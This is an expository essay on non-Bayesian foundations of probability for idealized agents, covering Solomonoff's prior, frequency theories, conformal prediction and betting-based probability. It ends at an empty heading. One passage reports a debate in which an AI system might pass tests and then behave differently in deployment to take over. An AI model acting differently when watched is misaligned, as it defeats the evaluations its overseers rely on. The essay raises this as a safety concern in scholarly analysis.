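# Non-Bayesian foundations of probability for idealized agents

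## What a Bayesian idealized agent needs before it starts

An idealized agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner with few or no practical limits on memory and computing time. Philosophers use such models to study what rational belief would be, and computer scientists use them to state what a learning system should approximate. The usual model is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for every hypothesis it considers and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data arrive.

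Over the past century, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have built alternatives to the Bayesian foundation of probability. Some define probability through long-run frequencies or betting games. Others require only that forecasts match frequencies, and still others represent a state of belief as a set of probability distributions. Logical induction assigns prices to mathematical sentences that nobody has proved yet. Most of these proposals make sense only as responses to particular requirements of the Bayesian model, and the most demanding requirements apply before the agent has seen any data.

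### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The credences an agent assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data are its prior. When evidence e arrives, the agent conditions on it, which means that it replaces its credence in each hypothesis h by

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. It sees one head. That head had probability 0.7 under one hypothesis, 0.3 under the other and 0.5 on average, so the credence in the 70% coin rises to 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.7. A second head raises it to about 0.84.

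The best-known reason for making credences obey the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for 1.20 dollars. The agent collects 1 dollar whatever the weather, so it loses 20 cents. (If the two credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead.) Credences are coherent if they don't allow a guaranteed loss of this kind, and the coherent credences are the ones that satisfy the probability axioms. A related argument covers how credences change over time. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), conditioning is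 the only way of updating that keeps an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday.

Coherence barely constrains the prior. An agent can be coherent and still have credence 0.999 that the sun will not rise tomorrow. On the mainstream Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg (2026) describes it in *Solomonoff induction*, a rational agent must have coherent credences and update them by conditioning, while its prior expresses assumptions about the world that have no absolute justification.

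### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to serve for every problem. Encode the observations as a string x of zeros and ones, and let v(x) be the probability, under hypothesis v, that the data begin with x. For an ordinary probability distribution v(x) = v(x0) + v(x1), since a sequence that begins with x has to go on with a 0 or a 1. Now take a list of hypotheses, give each one a positive weight wᵥ so that the weights add up to at most 1, and mix them:

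ξ(x) = Σ wᵥ v(x).

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1) / ξ(x), by ordinary conditioning. In the version in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the list covers a very broad computable class, and each hypothesis v has weight 2^(−K(v)). K(v), the Kolmogorov complexity of v, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes v. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A prior that gives positive weight to everything in such a class, and more weight to shorter descriptions, is called a universal prior.

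The case for the mixture rests on one line of algebra. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵥ v(x), for every string x and every v on the list.

This property is dominance: ξ always gives the data at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that v gives them. To see what it buys, charge a forecaster −ln p at every step, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that actually came up. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a forecast of 0.01 for something that then happens costs 4.6. The probability of a whole string is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the logarithms add up and the total loss of the mixture on x is simply −ln ξ(x). Regret means how much worse an agent does than a stated benchmark, summed over time. With v as the benchmark it comes to

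ln( v(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/wᵥ).

The bound holds for every data sequence, however it was generated. If a forecasting method has a 100-bit program, the mixture's regret against it is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. Over a million forecasts, that averages less than 0.0001 per forecast.

Convergence to the truth requires an extra assumption, realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The regret bound does not need this assumption. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) restates Solomonoff's central theorem for data from some computable distribution μ. The expected squared gaps between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over all time, stay below roughly 0.35 × K(μ). An infinite sum of squared gaps can stay finite only if the gaps shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities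 with probability 1.

One oddity of the list needs explaining. The natural choice would be all computable probability distributions and nothing else, but no program can print that list. Some programs produce a few bits and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can weed them out, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out, so anyone who wants to approximate the mixture has to leave them in. Such programs lose probability. If one of them, fed with random bits, prints 0 on 40% of its inputs, prints 1 on another 40% and hangs on the rest, a fifth of its probability has gone before the first bit. In general v(x) can exceed v(x0) + v(x1), and an assignment that may leak in this way is a semimeasure. (Wyeth and Hutter discuss reading the leak as a chance that the sequence ends, or as plain ignorance, which turns a semimeasure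 into a set of distributions.)

Allowing semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one, makes a universal mixture possible. A program can list all the semimeasures that some program approximates from below, and the mixture over that list is itself on the list. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that nothing similar is possible for computable distributions. Given any computable forecaster, we can build an infinite sequence by repeatedly computing its probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives at most one half. This sequence is computable because the forecaster is. The forecaster loses at least ln 2 at every step, while the short program that generates the sequence would lose nothing, so the forecaster's regret grows without limit and it cannot be universal.

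Sterkenburg doubts that semimeasures get around this. The values ξ(x) can be approximated from below, but the forecasts are ratios of these values and can be approximated only in a weaker sense. The approximations converge to the right number, but we can't tell at any stage how close they are. Sterkenburg asks why, if computability must be given up anyway, we shouldn't return to the plain mixture over computable distributions, which is at least a genuine probability distribution. The most likely answer, found in Hutter's paper, is that semimeasures are the widest class, among those the paper compares, that anything approximable can dominate. It is less clear whether that is a reason to believe the forecasts or only a reason for mathematicians to like the object.

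### Which machine, and which approximation

A program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But one can design a universal machine on which the second program is shorter, and the prior based on that machine favors a 1 as the next bit.

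Defenders of the universal prior reply that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the two priors dominate each other and assign probability zero to the same events. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that, with probability 1, the priors' forecasts converge as data accumulate. This doesn't help someone who has seen ten zeros and wants to predict the eleventh bit, but Neth grants the reply for the sake of argument.

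The other standard complaint is that no algorithm computes ξ, so no scientist or machine can use it. The usual reply is to approximate ξ, for instance by cutting off the search for short programs after a fixed time, and to keep the exact prior as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard". People still use it that way. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes ideal decision-making through AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior over environments, and acknowledges that AIXI is not computable.

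Neth argues that each reply undermines the other. A usable approximation must be computable, and it must be a genuine probability distribution to be safe from Dutch books. Putnam's construction shows that any such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. An approximation made with another machine or cutoff may give probability zero to a different sequence. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then doesn't apply, because the two approximations don't give probability zero to the same events.

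For example, suppose one forecaster always gives the next bit a probability of one half, while another splits its prior evenly between that hypothesis and the hypothesis that every bit is zero. After ten zeros, the second forecaster gives about 0.9995 to another zero, and the first still gives 0.5. If the zeros continue, the second approaches certainty that they will never stop, while the first still gives that outcome probability zero. The shared evidence drives them toward maximal disagreement. Neth cites a general result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior leaves open something another rules out, the first must give positive probability to ending in maximal disagreement with the second. Even the forecaster that always says one half can count as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior, since Sterkenburg observes that any computable method does under some choice of universal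 machine and cutoff.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events would mean jointly excluding some computable sequences before any data came in, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A referee put a better objection to Neth, that the agent's real credences may be Solomonoff's and the approximations only tools for calculating and reporting them. Neth answers that a physical system can plausibly hold only a computable prior, but leaves open what it takes for a system to hold a prior at all, which is the weakest point in the argument. Even if the referee is right, someone building a system still has to choose an approximation. The system's behavior will depend on that choice, and making it means choosing assumptions about the world.

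### When the truth is not on the list

Go back to the agent that considers only a 30% coin and a 70% coin, and let the coin be fair. Realizability now fails. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails:

odds = (7/3)^(heads − tails).

A surplus of six heads gives odds of about 161 to 1 for a hypothesis that is false. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by six or more about 62% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, they differ by 68 or more about half the time, which gives odds above 10^25 to 1. The surplus of a fair coin keeps returning to zero, so the agent never stops swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

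The regret bound still holds, so the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than ln 2. But each hypothesis loses 0.78 per toss on average, while a constant forecast of one half loses 0.69. The agent's regret against the fair-coin forecast that its prior left out therefore grows by about 0.09 per toss in the long run. If the list of hypotheses contains the truth, wrong weights add at most ln(1/wᵥ) to the agent's regret in total, whereas a missing hypothesis can add to it at every step. Statisticians have separately reached a similar conclusion. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) calls a wrong model somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence fades as the sample grows.

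*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a coin example in which the agent considers biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and finds that the problem disappears once the agent also considers every bias in between, because the true bias is then among them. The swings occur only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions: according to *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), an agent that compares biases of 0.4 and 0.42 comes to favor 0.42, which is closer to the truth. But an agent can forecast poorly even when it clearly favors one hypothesis. In an example from *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, the forecasts are on average close to one half after a few tosses, then get worse with more data as the credence concentrates on 0.6.

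A universal prior can handle this simple coin example because a fair coin has a very short program. Demski and Garrabrant warn that, in general, an agent without realizability may end up with credences that do not match frequencies, bad estimates of averages and hidden quantities, and the wrong causal structure. They add that the bounded-loss guarantee covers only AIXI's predictions. The optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

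### Unproved theorems, and agents inside their worlds

A coherent agent's credences must also respect logical implication. If A logically implies B, the agent cannot give A more credence than B, and it must give every theorem a credence of 1. Consider an agent with credence 0.5 that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It will pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns 1 dollar if the number is prime. Because 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, the loss is guaranteed before the bet is made. This is a Dutch book in the strict sense, even though the agent went wrong only by not doing the arithmetic. An agent that is safe against every such bet must know all the consequences of its beliefs. The standard Bayesian model assumes this property, called logical omniscience.

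Real reasoners face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles but that the agent has not yet worked out. Demski and Garrabrant explain why a prior over mathematical statements, updated on each new proof, fails to handle this uncertainty. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis. Its credences swing about as the agent learns new theorems and do not approach sensible estimates, as happened to the agent with the fair coin.

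The difficulty also affects ordinary empirical learning. Conditioning requires P(e | h), the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis. If h consists of some laws of physics and an initial state of the universe, the agent may be unable to finish computing that probability, and then it cannot tell how much credence h deserves.

All the agents so far have stood outside the world they learn about. AIXI is the extreme case, since it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it. An actual reasoner is part of its world. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include every detail of the reasoner, including the model itself, so the self-model would be as big as the whole reasoner and leave no room for anything else. Demski and Garrabrant allow for one way around this, in which a small agent might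 hold a short, exact description of the universe but be unable to work out most of what follows from it. The truth is then among the agent's hypotheses, and its problem is logical uncertainty, which ordinary conditioning does not handle either.

More memory would not remove every obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build to prove it wrong, so any route it shows will be false. Putnam's sequence works the same way, because the world takes the forecast as input and does the opposite. Any game between players who try to predict each other can create a similar problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) asks which class of hypotheses would make the realizability assumption least restrictive. The strongest Bayesian reply to the whole difficulty depends on finding a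 class that can include the agents themselves, with the help of a reflective oracle, a device that randomizes where a definite answer would be contradictory.

Any alternative foundation raises three questions. Does it remove the need for a universal prior, or does the choice of machine and weights reappear in another form, such as a choice of which tests or bettors to consider? Does it handle forecasts that affect what they predict, and mathematical statements that nobody has proved, any better than the Bayesian approach does? And if somebody used it to specify how an AI system should reason, what would they have to include that a Bayesian would not, and what could they leave out?

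## Frequency theories: random sequences and guaranteed error rates

Frequency theories are one alternative to the Bayesian model. On these theories, a probability of 0.7 is a fact about a long series of events, much as an average height is a fact about a population. If that is right, an idealized agent may not need a prior, because it can look for its probabilities in the world.

The word "frequentist" has two meanings. Shafer (2016), in *What does “frequentist” mean?*, traces the first to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who in 1936 used it for people who define an event's probability as its long-run relative frequency. Most statisticians who call themselves frequentists don't hold that view, and Shafer explains why it would not suit them. Bernoulli's theorem of 1713 states that in a large number of independent trials of an event with probability p, there is a probability close to 1 that the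 observed frequency will be close to p. If p is a frequency by definition, the theorem seems pointless, and the "probability close to 1" would also have to be a frequency, in some longer series of series. Statisticians instead read this probability as practical certainty. They assume that an event of tiny probability, singled out in advance, will not happen, a rule called Cournot's principle.

These statisticians use frequencies as a standard for judging methods. A good method has a guaranteed error rate, such as one wrong interval in twenty, whatever the truth is. This standard can hold even if the frequency definition of probability fails, so the two need separate treatment.

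### Von Mises's collectives

Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture from 1940, sets out the best-known version of the definition. Probabilities exist only within a collective, an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions:

1. The relative frequency of each result tends to a limit, which is the probability of that result.
2. The limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence picked out by a place selection. This is a rule that decides whether to keep the nth result by looking only at n and at the earlier results.

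The second condition excludes sequences like 010101…, where half the digits are ones but the rule "keep every second digit" yields only ones. That sequence never has two ones in a row, whereas with a fair coin they should turn up a quarter of the time. Von Mises wanted frequencies like this one to follow from the definition. In everyday terms, the condition means that no gambling system works, since a gambler who chooses which rounds to bet on does no better than one who bets on all of them.

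It is difficult to say which rules count. As EBSCO's *Mises Develops the Frequency Theory of Probability* explains, every subsequence corresponds to some infinite list of "keep" and "discard". One of those lists keeps exactly the 1s. If such lists counted as rules, only sequences that eventually settle on a single symbol could be collectives. Abraham Wald and A. H. Copeland found that if the rules form a countable set, meaning they can be numbered first, second, third and so on, then infinitely many sequences pass every test. This is because a sequence of fair coin flips fails any one rule with probability zero, and countably many zeros add up to zero. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed a natural choice of rules, those that a computer program can carry out.

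Church's choice is awkward for mathematics because it means that no computable sequence is a collective unless it settles on one symbol. For example, we can form a sequence from the digits of π by writing 1 for each 7 and 0 for any other digit. A program can compute π, so the permitted rules include one that selects exactly the sevens, and the sequence is not a collective. An agent that hasn't computed the millionth digit of π therefore gets no support from this theory for a 10% credence that the digit is a 7. Supporting that credence would require a narrower class of rules, such as those that run within a time limit, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one limit to another.

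### Ville's objection

In the 1930s Jean Ville proved that no countable class of rules is enough to guarantee randomness. For any such class, there is a sequence that satisfies both of von Mises's conditions with limit one half, but in which the ones never outnumber the zeros, so the frequency of ones approaches one half from below.

Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2006), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a construction for finitely many rules that is short enough to try by hand. Take two rules, "keep every bit" and "keep each bit that follows a 0". Before writing each bit, note which of the rules would keep it, and count how many times exactly that combination of rules has come up before. Write 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. This produces

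0011 0011 0011 …

Half the bits are ones, and so are half the bits that follow a 0. Yet every 1 can be paired with an earlier 0, so the ones never outnumber the zeros at any point in the sequence. Lieb and colleagues handle an infinite list of rules by introducing them gradually, so that each rule selects bits often enough for its zeros and ones to balance.

With a fair coin, the chance that heads never takes the lead is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, and it shrinks to zero as the tosses continue. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the count of heads strays from half the tosses, implies that large swings in both directions continue forever. In the constructed sequence, by contrast, the ones never take the lead, and their deficit grows far more slowly than a coin's swings would.

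Von Mises wanted a calculus that starts from known frequencies and derives others. Ville's theorem leaves that calculus intact, because any particular calculation uses only a countable set of selections. But the two conditions on collectives don't capture randomness. An agent that knew only that a sequence was a collective would have no reason to be surprised if ones trailed zeros for a billion tosses. To fix this, Ville proposed testing sequences with gamblers who can vary their stakes as well as choose which rounds to bet on.

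### Frequencies as a guide for an agent

Von Mises refused to apply probability to isolated facts. For example, he held that the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth has no probability, because it belongs to no series of repeated observations. An idealized agent faces many questions of this kind, including most questions about unproved theorems.

Other events belong to too many series. Von Mises's standard example is the death rate among healthy 40-year-old men. Suppose an insurer has to quote a price to a 40-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons. The frequency of survival to 41 differs among 40-year-olds, smokers and runners, and choosing which frequency to use is called the reference class problem. Von Mises accepted that the same event can have different probabilities in different collectives. That is harmless for someone describing populations, but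 the insurer needs a single price. Using the narrowest class doesn't help, since the class of men exactly like this one has one member. The insurer has to decide which similarities matter, partly before seeing the data, and a Bayesian expresses that judgment in the prior.

A limiting frequency also places no constraint on any finite number of observations. Adding a million zeros to the front of a collective produces another collective with the same limit, so a million observations rule out no value of the probability. Von Mises replied that geometry also uses infinite straight lines, although every real line is finite. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that infinite sequences have properties that finite ones lack. For example, reordering the digits of 010101… as 001001001… changes the limit from one half to one third, whereas no reordering changes the frequency in a finite series.

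Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, has a better reply than the analogy with geometry. A sphere's surface-to-volume ratio is 3/r, which tends to zero as the radius r grows. Zero closely approximates the ratio for very large spheres, and nobody has to believe in an infinite one. Similarly, a limiting frequency can approximately describe a long finite series whose frequencies are roughly stable. I think most physicists' use of probability would fit this account, but an agent needs more. Steeger restricts the account to objective probabilities in science, which excludes, for example, one's confidence that it will rain tomorrow. And partway through a series, an agent still has to judge whether the frequencies have become stable. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023) drops the assumption that frequencies ever stabilize, and treats a frequency that never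 converges as the mathematical model of unstable data.

### Error rates without a prior

The second kind of frequentism asks less of the world. Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals show how a prior can drop out. Let θ be an unknown quantity and x an observation whose probabilities depend on it. For each possible θ, fix in advance a range into which x falls 90% of the time. Then, on seeing x, announce all the values of θ whose range contains it. Suppose θ takes one value in a fraction w of all cases and another value in the rest. The announcement is right in

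0.9 × w + 0.9 × (1 − w) = 0.9

of the cases, so w cancels. Von Mises stresses that the 90% holds whatever the prior may be, and he sees no conflict with Bayes's formula, because the two methods answer questions about different collectives.

His own example shows the difference. Let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, where θ is at most 1. A valid 90% statement is that θ lies between x and 10x. If x is 0.3, the statement puts θ between 0.3 and 3, which is certain because θ is at most 1. All the mistakes therefore occur when x is below 0.1. If θ is 1, the statement is wrong whenever x is below 0.1 and right otherwise. An agent that has seen x = 0.05 would be foolish to treat the 90% as its credence.

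Neyman's guarantee also needs a model class that specifies the probabilities of x for every possible θ. If the true probabilities aren't in that class, the guarantee no longer holds. The method therefore still assumes realizability, although it doesn't require prior weights on the values of θ.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, replaces the model class with a symmetry assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent.

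Suppose a program estimates the weight of parcels from photographs. We test it on 19 parcels that were not used to train it, and the largest error is 310 grams. The program estimates that the next parcel weighs 2,000 grams, so we give an interval from 1,690 to 2,310. If the 20 parcels are exchangeable, so are the 20 errors, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The new error is therefore larger than the other 19 with probability 1/20 (or less, if there are ties). With probability at least 95%, the new error is no more than 310 grams and the interval contains the true weight.

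The general recipe, in the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present, uses any score that measures how badly a case fits the program's predictions. With n past scores and a permitted error rate α, compute

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and admit every outcome whose score is no higher than the kth smallest past score. With 19 scores and α = 0.05, k is 19, the largest. With 99 scores it is 95. With 18 it is 19, which doesn't exist, and the method has to admit every possible outcome.

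The argument holds even if the program predicts badly. A program with large errors gets wide intervals. The agent from the last section that considered only a 30% coin and a 70% coin could use its forecasts as scores and still have valid sets for a fair coin. But the sets would not be much use, because a 95% set for the next toss of a fair coin must contain both heads and tails at least 90% of the time.

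Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that any procedure that achieves 95% coverage for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal procedure with some choice of score. They also show that the score that gives the smallest sets on average is the inverse of the true probability density of the outcome given the features of the case. This density is what the agent is trying to learn, so a Bayesian model can still be useful as a source of scores. If its prior is poor, the sets get larger but still have 95% coverage.

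### What the 95% leaves out

The 95% is an average over both the past data and the new case (*Bayes with No Shame*, 2026). For our particular 19 errors, the true coverage of future parcels may be higher or lower than 95%. If the parcels are independent, there is about a one in seven chance that it is below 90%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases, and *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) warns that coverage can be much worse than advertised for the hard ones. If nine parcels in ten are easy and the intervals always cover them, the intervals can miss half of the remaining parcels and still reach 95% overall. Someone with an oddly shaped parcel would like a guarantee for parcels of that shape. Such guarantees are possible for a few broad categories with enough data in each. But Tibshirani and colleagues show that when a feature varies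 continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every value of it, for every distribution, must give intervals of infinite average length if outcomes can be any real number. This is a formal version of the reference class problem, because the exact value at hand has almost certainly never occurred before, and without some assumption of smoothness the data put no limits on what happens there. On average, the method does no better than one that ignores the data and allows every outcome 95% of the time and no outcome the rest.

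Everything rests on exchangeability too. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), mild violations cost only a little coverage, for instance when outcomes slowly become more variable. Forecasts that affect what they predict can violate it completely. A road builder who reads the announced interval and then picks a route outside it brings the coverage down to zero. (Some calibration methods do offer guarantees against an opponent of this kind, though of a different sort.)

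### Filan and Garriga-Alonso

*On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* is a debate between two AI alignment researchers, Daniel Filan and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, over whether frequentist or Bayesian thinking serves their field better. Garriga-Alonso defended frequentism in the second sense, the practice of working out what a runnable algorithm guarantees. Bayesian theory prescribes an ideal that no real algorithm meets, and it provides little information about algorithms that fall short. As evidence, Garriga-Alonso cited Bayesian neural networks, which need far more computation than ordinary ones for equal or worse results.

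I don't think this evidence favors either side much. Garriga-Alonso admitted that classical frequentist theory predicted that networks with so many parameters would fail. The statistician Radford Neal, in a comment, credited the success of large models more to trial and error than to any theory. He also reported that Bayesian methods beat the alternatives on many smaller problems.

Filan's best argument was that a theory should steer people toward good algorithms, and that testing can't do this if some candidates would behave well under test and then try to take over the world. People would need either a theory that steers them away from such systems or a way to inspect the systems' internals. This is a strong objection to relying on error rates, and it can be made precise using exchangeability. A measured error rate carries over from testing to use only if the two sets of cases are exchangeable,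 and a system that can tell them apart may behave differently in each.

This is not an argument for Bayes, and Filan didn't present it as one. Filan thought that understanding a Bayesian system would require understanding the events it has beliefs about, which might be inscrutable. Filan also considered logical induction closer to frequentism, because it has many "experts" compete without requiring any of them to be rational. Filan and Garriga-Alonso eventually agreed on Filan's draft statement that frequentism describes algorithms people can run, and that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. They still disagreed about an agent with no limits on computation, proof or self-knowledge. Filan held that such an agent can do no better than be Bayesian, while Garriga-Alonso thought that even then some states of belief are not probability distributions.

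### What takes the prior's place

De Finetti proved that an agent whose credences treat an infinite sequence of bits as exchangeable behaves exactly as if the bits came from a coin of unknown bias, with some prior over the bias. Assuming exchangeability therefore means accepting that some prior of this form is correct, without saying which. This is weaker than choosing a particular prior, but it still excludes a great deal. Such an agent gives 0101010101 the same probability as 0000011111, and it can never learn from data that a sequence alternates. An agent using Solomonoff's mixture would learn this within a few dozen bits on any ordinary choice of machine.

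A reader of the exchange between Filan and Garriga-Alonso raised a more general challenge based on Wald's complete class theorem. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. Apart from technical exceptions, the admissible methods are those that are Bayesian for some prior. A frequentist who uses an admissible method is therefore acting as a Bayesian with some prior would.

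The theorem makes it hard to claim that frequentist methods avoid the choice of a prior, but it doesn't show that the frequentist should have started from one. It assumes a list of possible worlds and a measure of error, and the matching prior may be one that nobody believes or could compute with. Garriga-Alonso conceded in the comments that different methods do better in different worlds, and that frequentist theorists mostly give up on choosing between them. A common policy is to prefer the method that does best in the worst world, which protects the agent if that world is the real one but can make it much less accurate otherwise.

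## Game-theoretic probability: testing forecasts by betting

Game-theoretic probability derives probabilities from betting. Ville worked out the central ideas in his 1939 thesis, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed them into a general foundation in books published in 2001 and 2019. Their theory doesn't assume that outcomes are random or that frequencies are stable. A forecaster offers odds and an opponent bets at those odds. The forecasts are judged to be bad if the opponent gets rich.

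Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009), in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, find the idea in Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat's letters of 1654. Two players, Peter and Paul, have to break off a game with a prize of 64 pistoles when Peter needs one more round to win and Paul needs two. Fermat imagined two more rounds, counted four equally likely cases, and gave Paul 16 pistoles because Paul wins in one of them. Pascal also reached 16, by working backward. If Paul won the next round, the players would be level and his position would be worth 32, so before that round it is worth half as much. Pascal's 16 is the price of Paul's position, because someone who starts with 16 pistoles and stakes everything on Paul in each round ends with 64 if Paul wins twice and with nothing otherwise. Paul's probability of winning, 1/4, is likewise the price of a payoff of 1 if he wins.

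### The betting protocol

The game has three players, Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. These are roles, which people, programs or the weather can fill. Skeptic starts with capital K₀ = 1 (K stands for capital here, not for Kolmogorov complexity). Each day n has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces a probability pₙ that the day's outcome will be 1.
2. Skeptic chooses a number sₙ of tickets. A ticket costs pₙ and pays 1 if the outcome is 1. The number can be a fraction, and a negative number means that Skeptic sells tickets.
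3. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, which is 0 or 1.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Every player sees every move. Skeptic must never risk going into debt, so with 1 dollar and a forecast of 0.5, Skeptic can buy at most two tickets. Without this rule, Skeptic could double the stake after every loss until a win came, and would almost certainly profit even against perfect forecasts. Skeptic's running wealth under the rule is called a capital process, or a nonnegative martingale.

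Take a Forecaster who announces 0.5 on each of 100 days, and let 60 of the days be successes. Skeptic stakes a fifth of the current capital on success every day. A winning stake doubles at this price, so a success multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. The order of the outcomes makes no difference, and Skeptic ends with

1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5

times the starting capital. With 50 successes, the same strategy would have lost 87% of it.

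The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens, without ever risking debt. If the rules require Forecaster to announce 0.5 every day, success on both of the first two days has upper probability 0.25, because Skeptic can double 0.25 twice by betting all of it on success each day. The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen. Here it is also 0.25, so the event has probability 0.25.

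If Forecaster may announce any forecast, a success on the first day has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0 until the forecast is made. The theory instead makes predictions about events whose upper probability is close to zero whatever Forecaster announces. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla restate Cournot's principle as the prediction that Skeptic will not multiply the capital at risk by a large factor. If Skeptic does, we should blame the forecasts.

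### Ville's inequality and the law of large numbers

By Ville's inequality, if a bettor starts with 1, the upper probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The proof uses a second bettor who starts with 1/c, copies the first bettor's stakes at 1/c of their size, and stops on reaching 1.

The inequality also holds in ordinary probability theory, where a distribution P generates the outcomes and Forecaster announces P's conditional probabilities. A bettor's average capital then stays at 1, so the chance of ever reaching c cannot exceed 1/c. In the example, the chance of ever reaching 7.5 is at most about 13%. Ville also proved a converse: for any event of probability zero, some strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich if the event happens. One such event is that the ones never take the lead, as in the sequences Ville used against von Mises.

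In the betting form of the law of large numbers, the average difference between outcome and forecast, yᵢ − pᵢ, over the first n days tends to zero, except in an event of upper probability zero. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla state the result for a slightly more general game. To prove it for the game here, we need a strategy that makes Skeptic rich whenever the average does not tend to zero.

Choose a number ε no larger than 1/2, and buy ε tickets for every dollar of current capital. Each day then multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(yₙ − pₙ), which is at least 1/2, so Skeptic never risks debt. Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² whenever t is at least −1/2, the logarithm of the capital after n days satisfies

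ln Kₙ ≥ ε × Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) − ε²n.

If the outcomes have exceeded the forecasts by more than 2ε per day on average, the first term is more than 2ε²n, and the capital is more than e^(ε²n). If this happens on infinitely many days, the capital grows without bound. Selling tickets instead of buying them gives the same result when the forecasts are too high.

Skeptic doesn't know the size or direction of the gap in advance, so he must split the starting dollar among many accounts. He puts 1/4 into buying and 1/4 into selling with ε = 1/2, then 1/8 into each with ε = 1/4, 1/16 into each with ε = 1/8, and so on, which uses up the dollar exactly. If the average gap doesn't tend to zero, it exceeds 2ε in one direction infinitely often for one of these values of ε, and the account for that direction and ε alone makes the total unbounded. Skeptic can stop at any target c, so the upper probability of this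 event is below 1/c for every c, and so is zero.

The combined accounts hold about $2.70 after 60 successes in 100 days at forecasts of 0.5, and about $41 million after 600 successes in 1,000 days at the same forecasts.

The proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes are produced. Even if Reality sees the forecast and the stake before choosing the outcome, either the gap closes or Skeptic gets rich.

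But the law alone is weak. A Forecaster who says 0.5 every day while the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1 satisfies it. To exploit those forecasts, Skeptic needs a different strategy that bets on alternation. Skeptic needs a separate strategy to exploit each kind of flaw, so good forecasts are the ones that no strategy in a large and varied set can exploit.

### E-values

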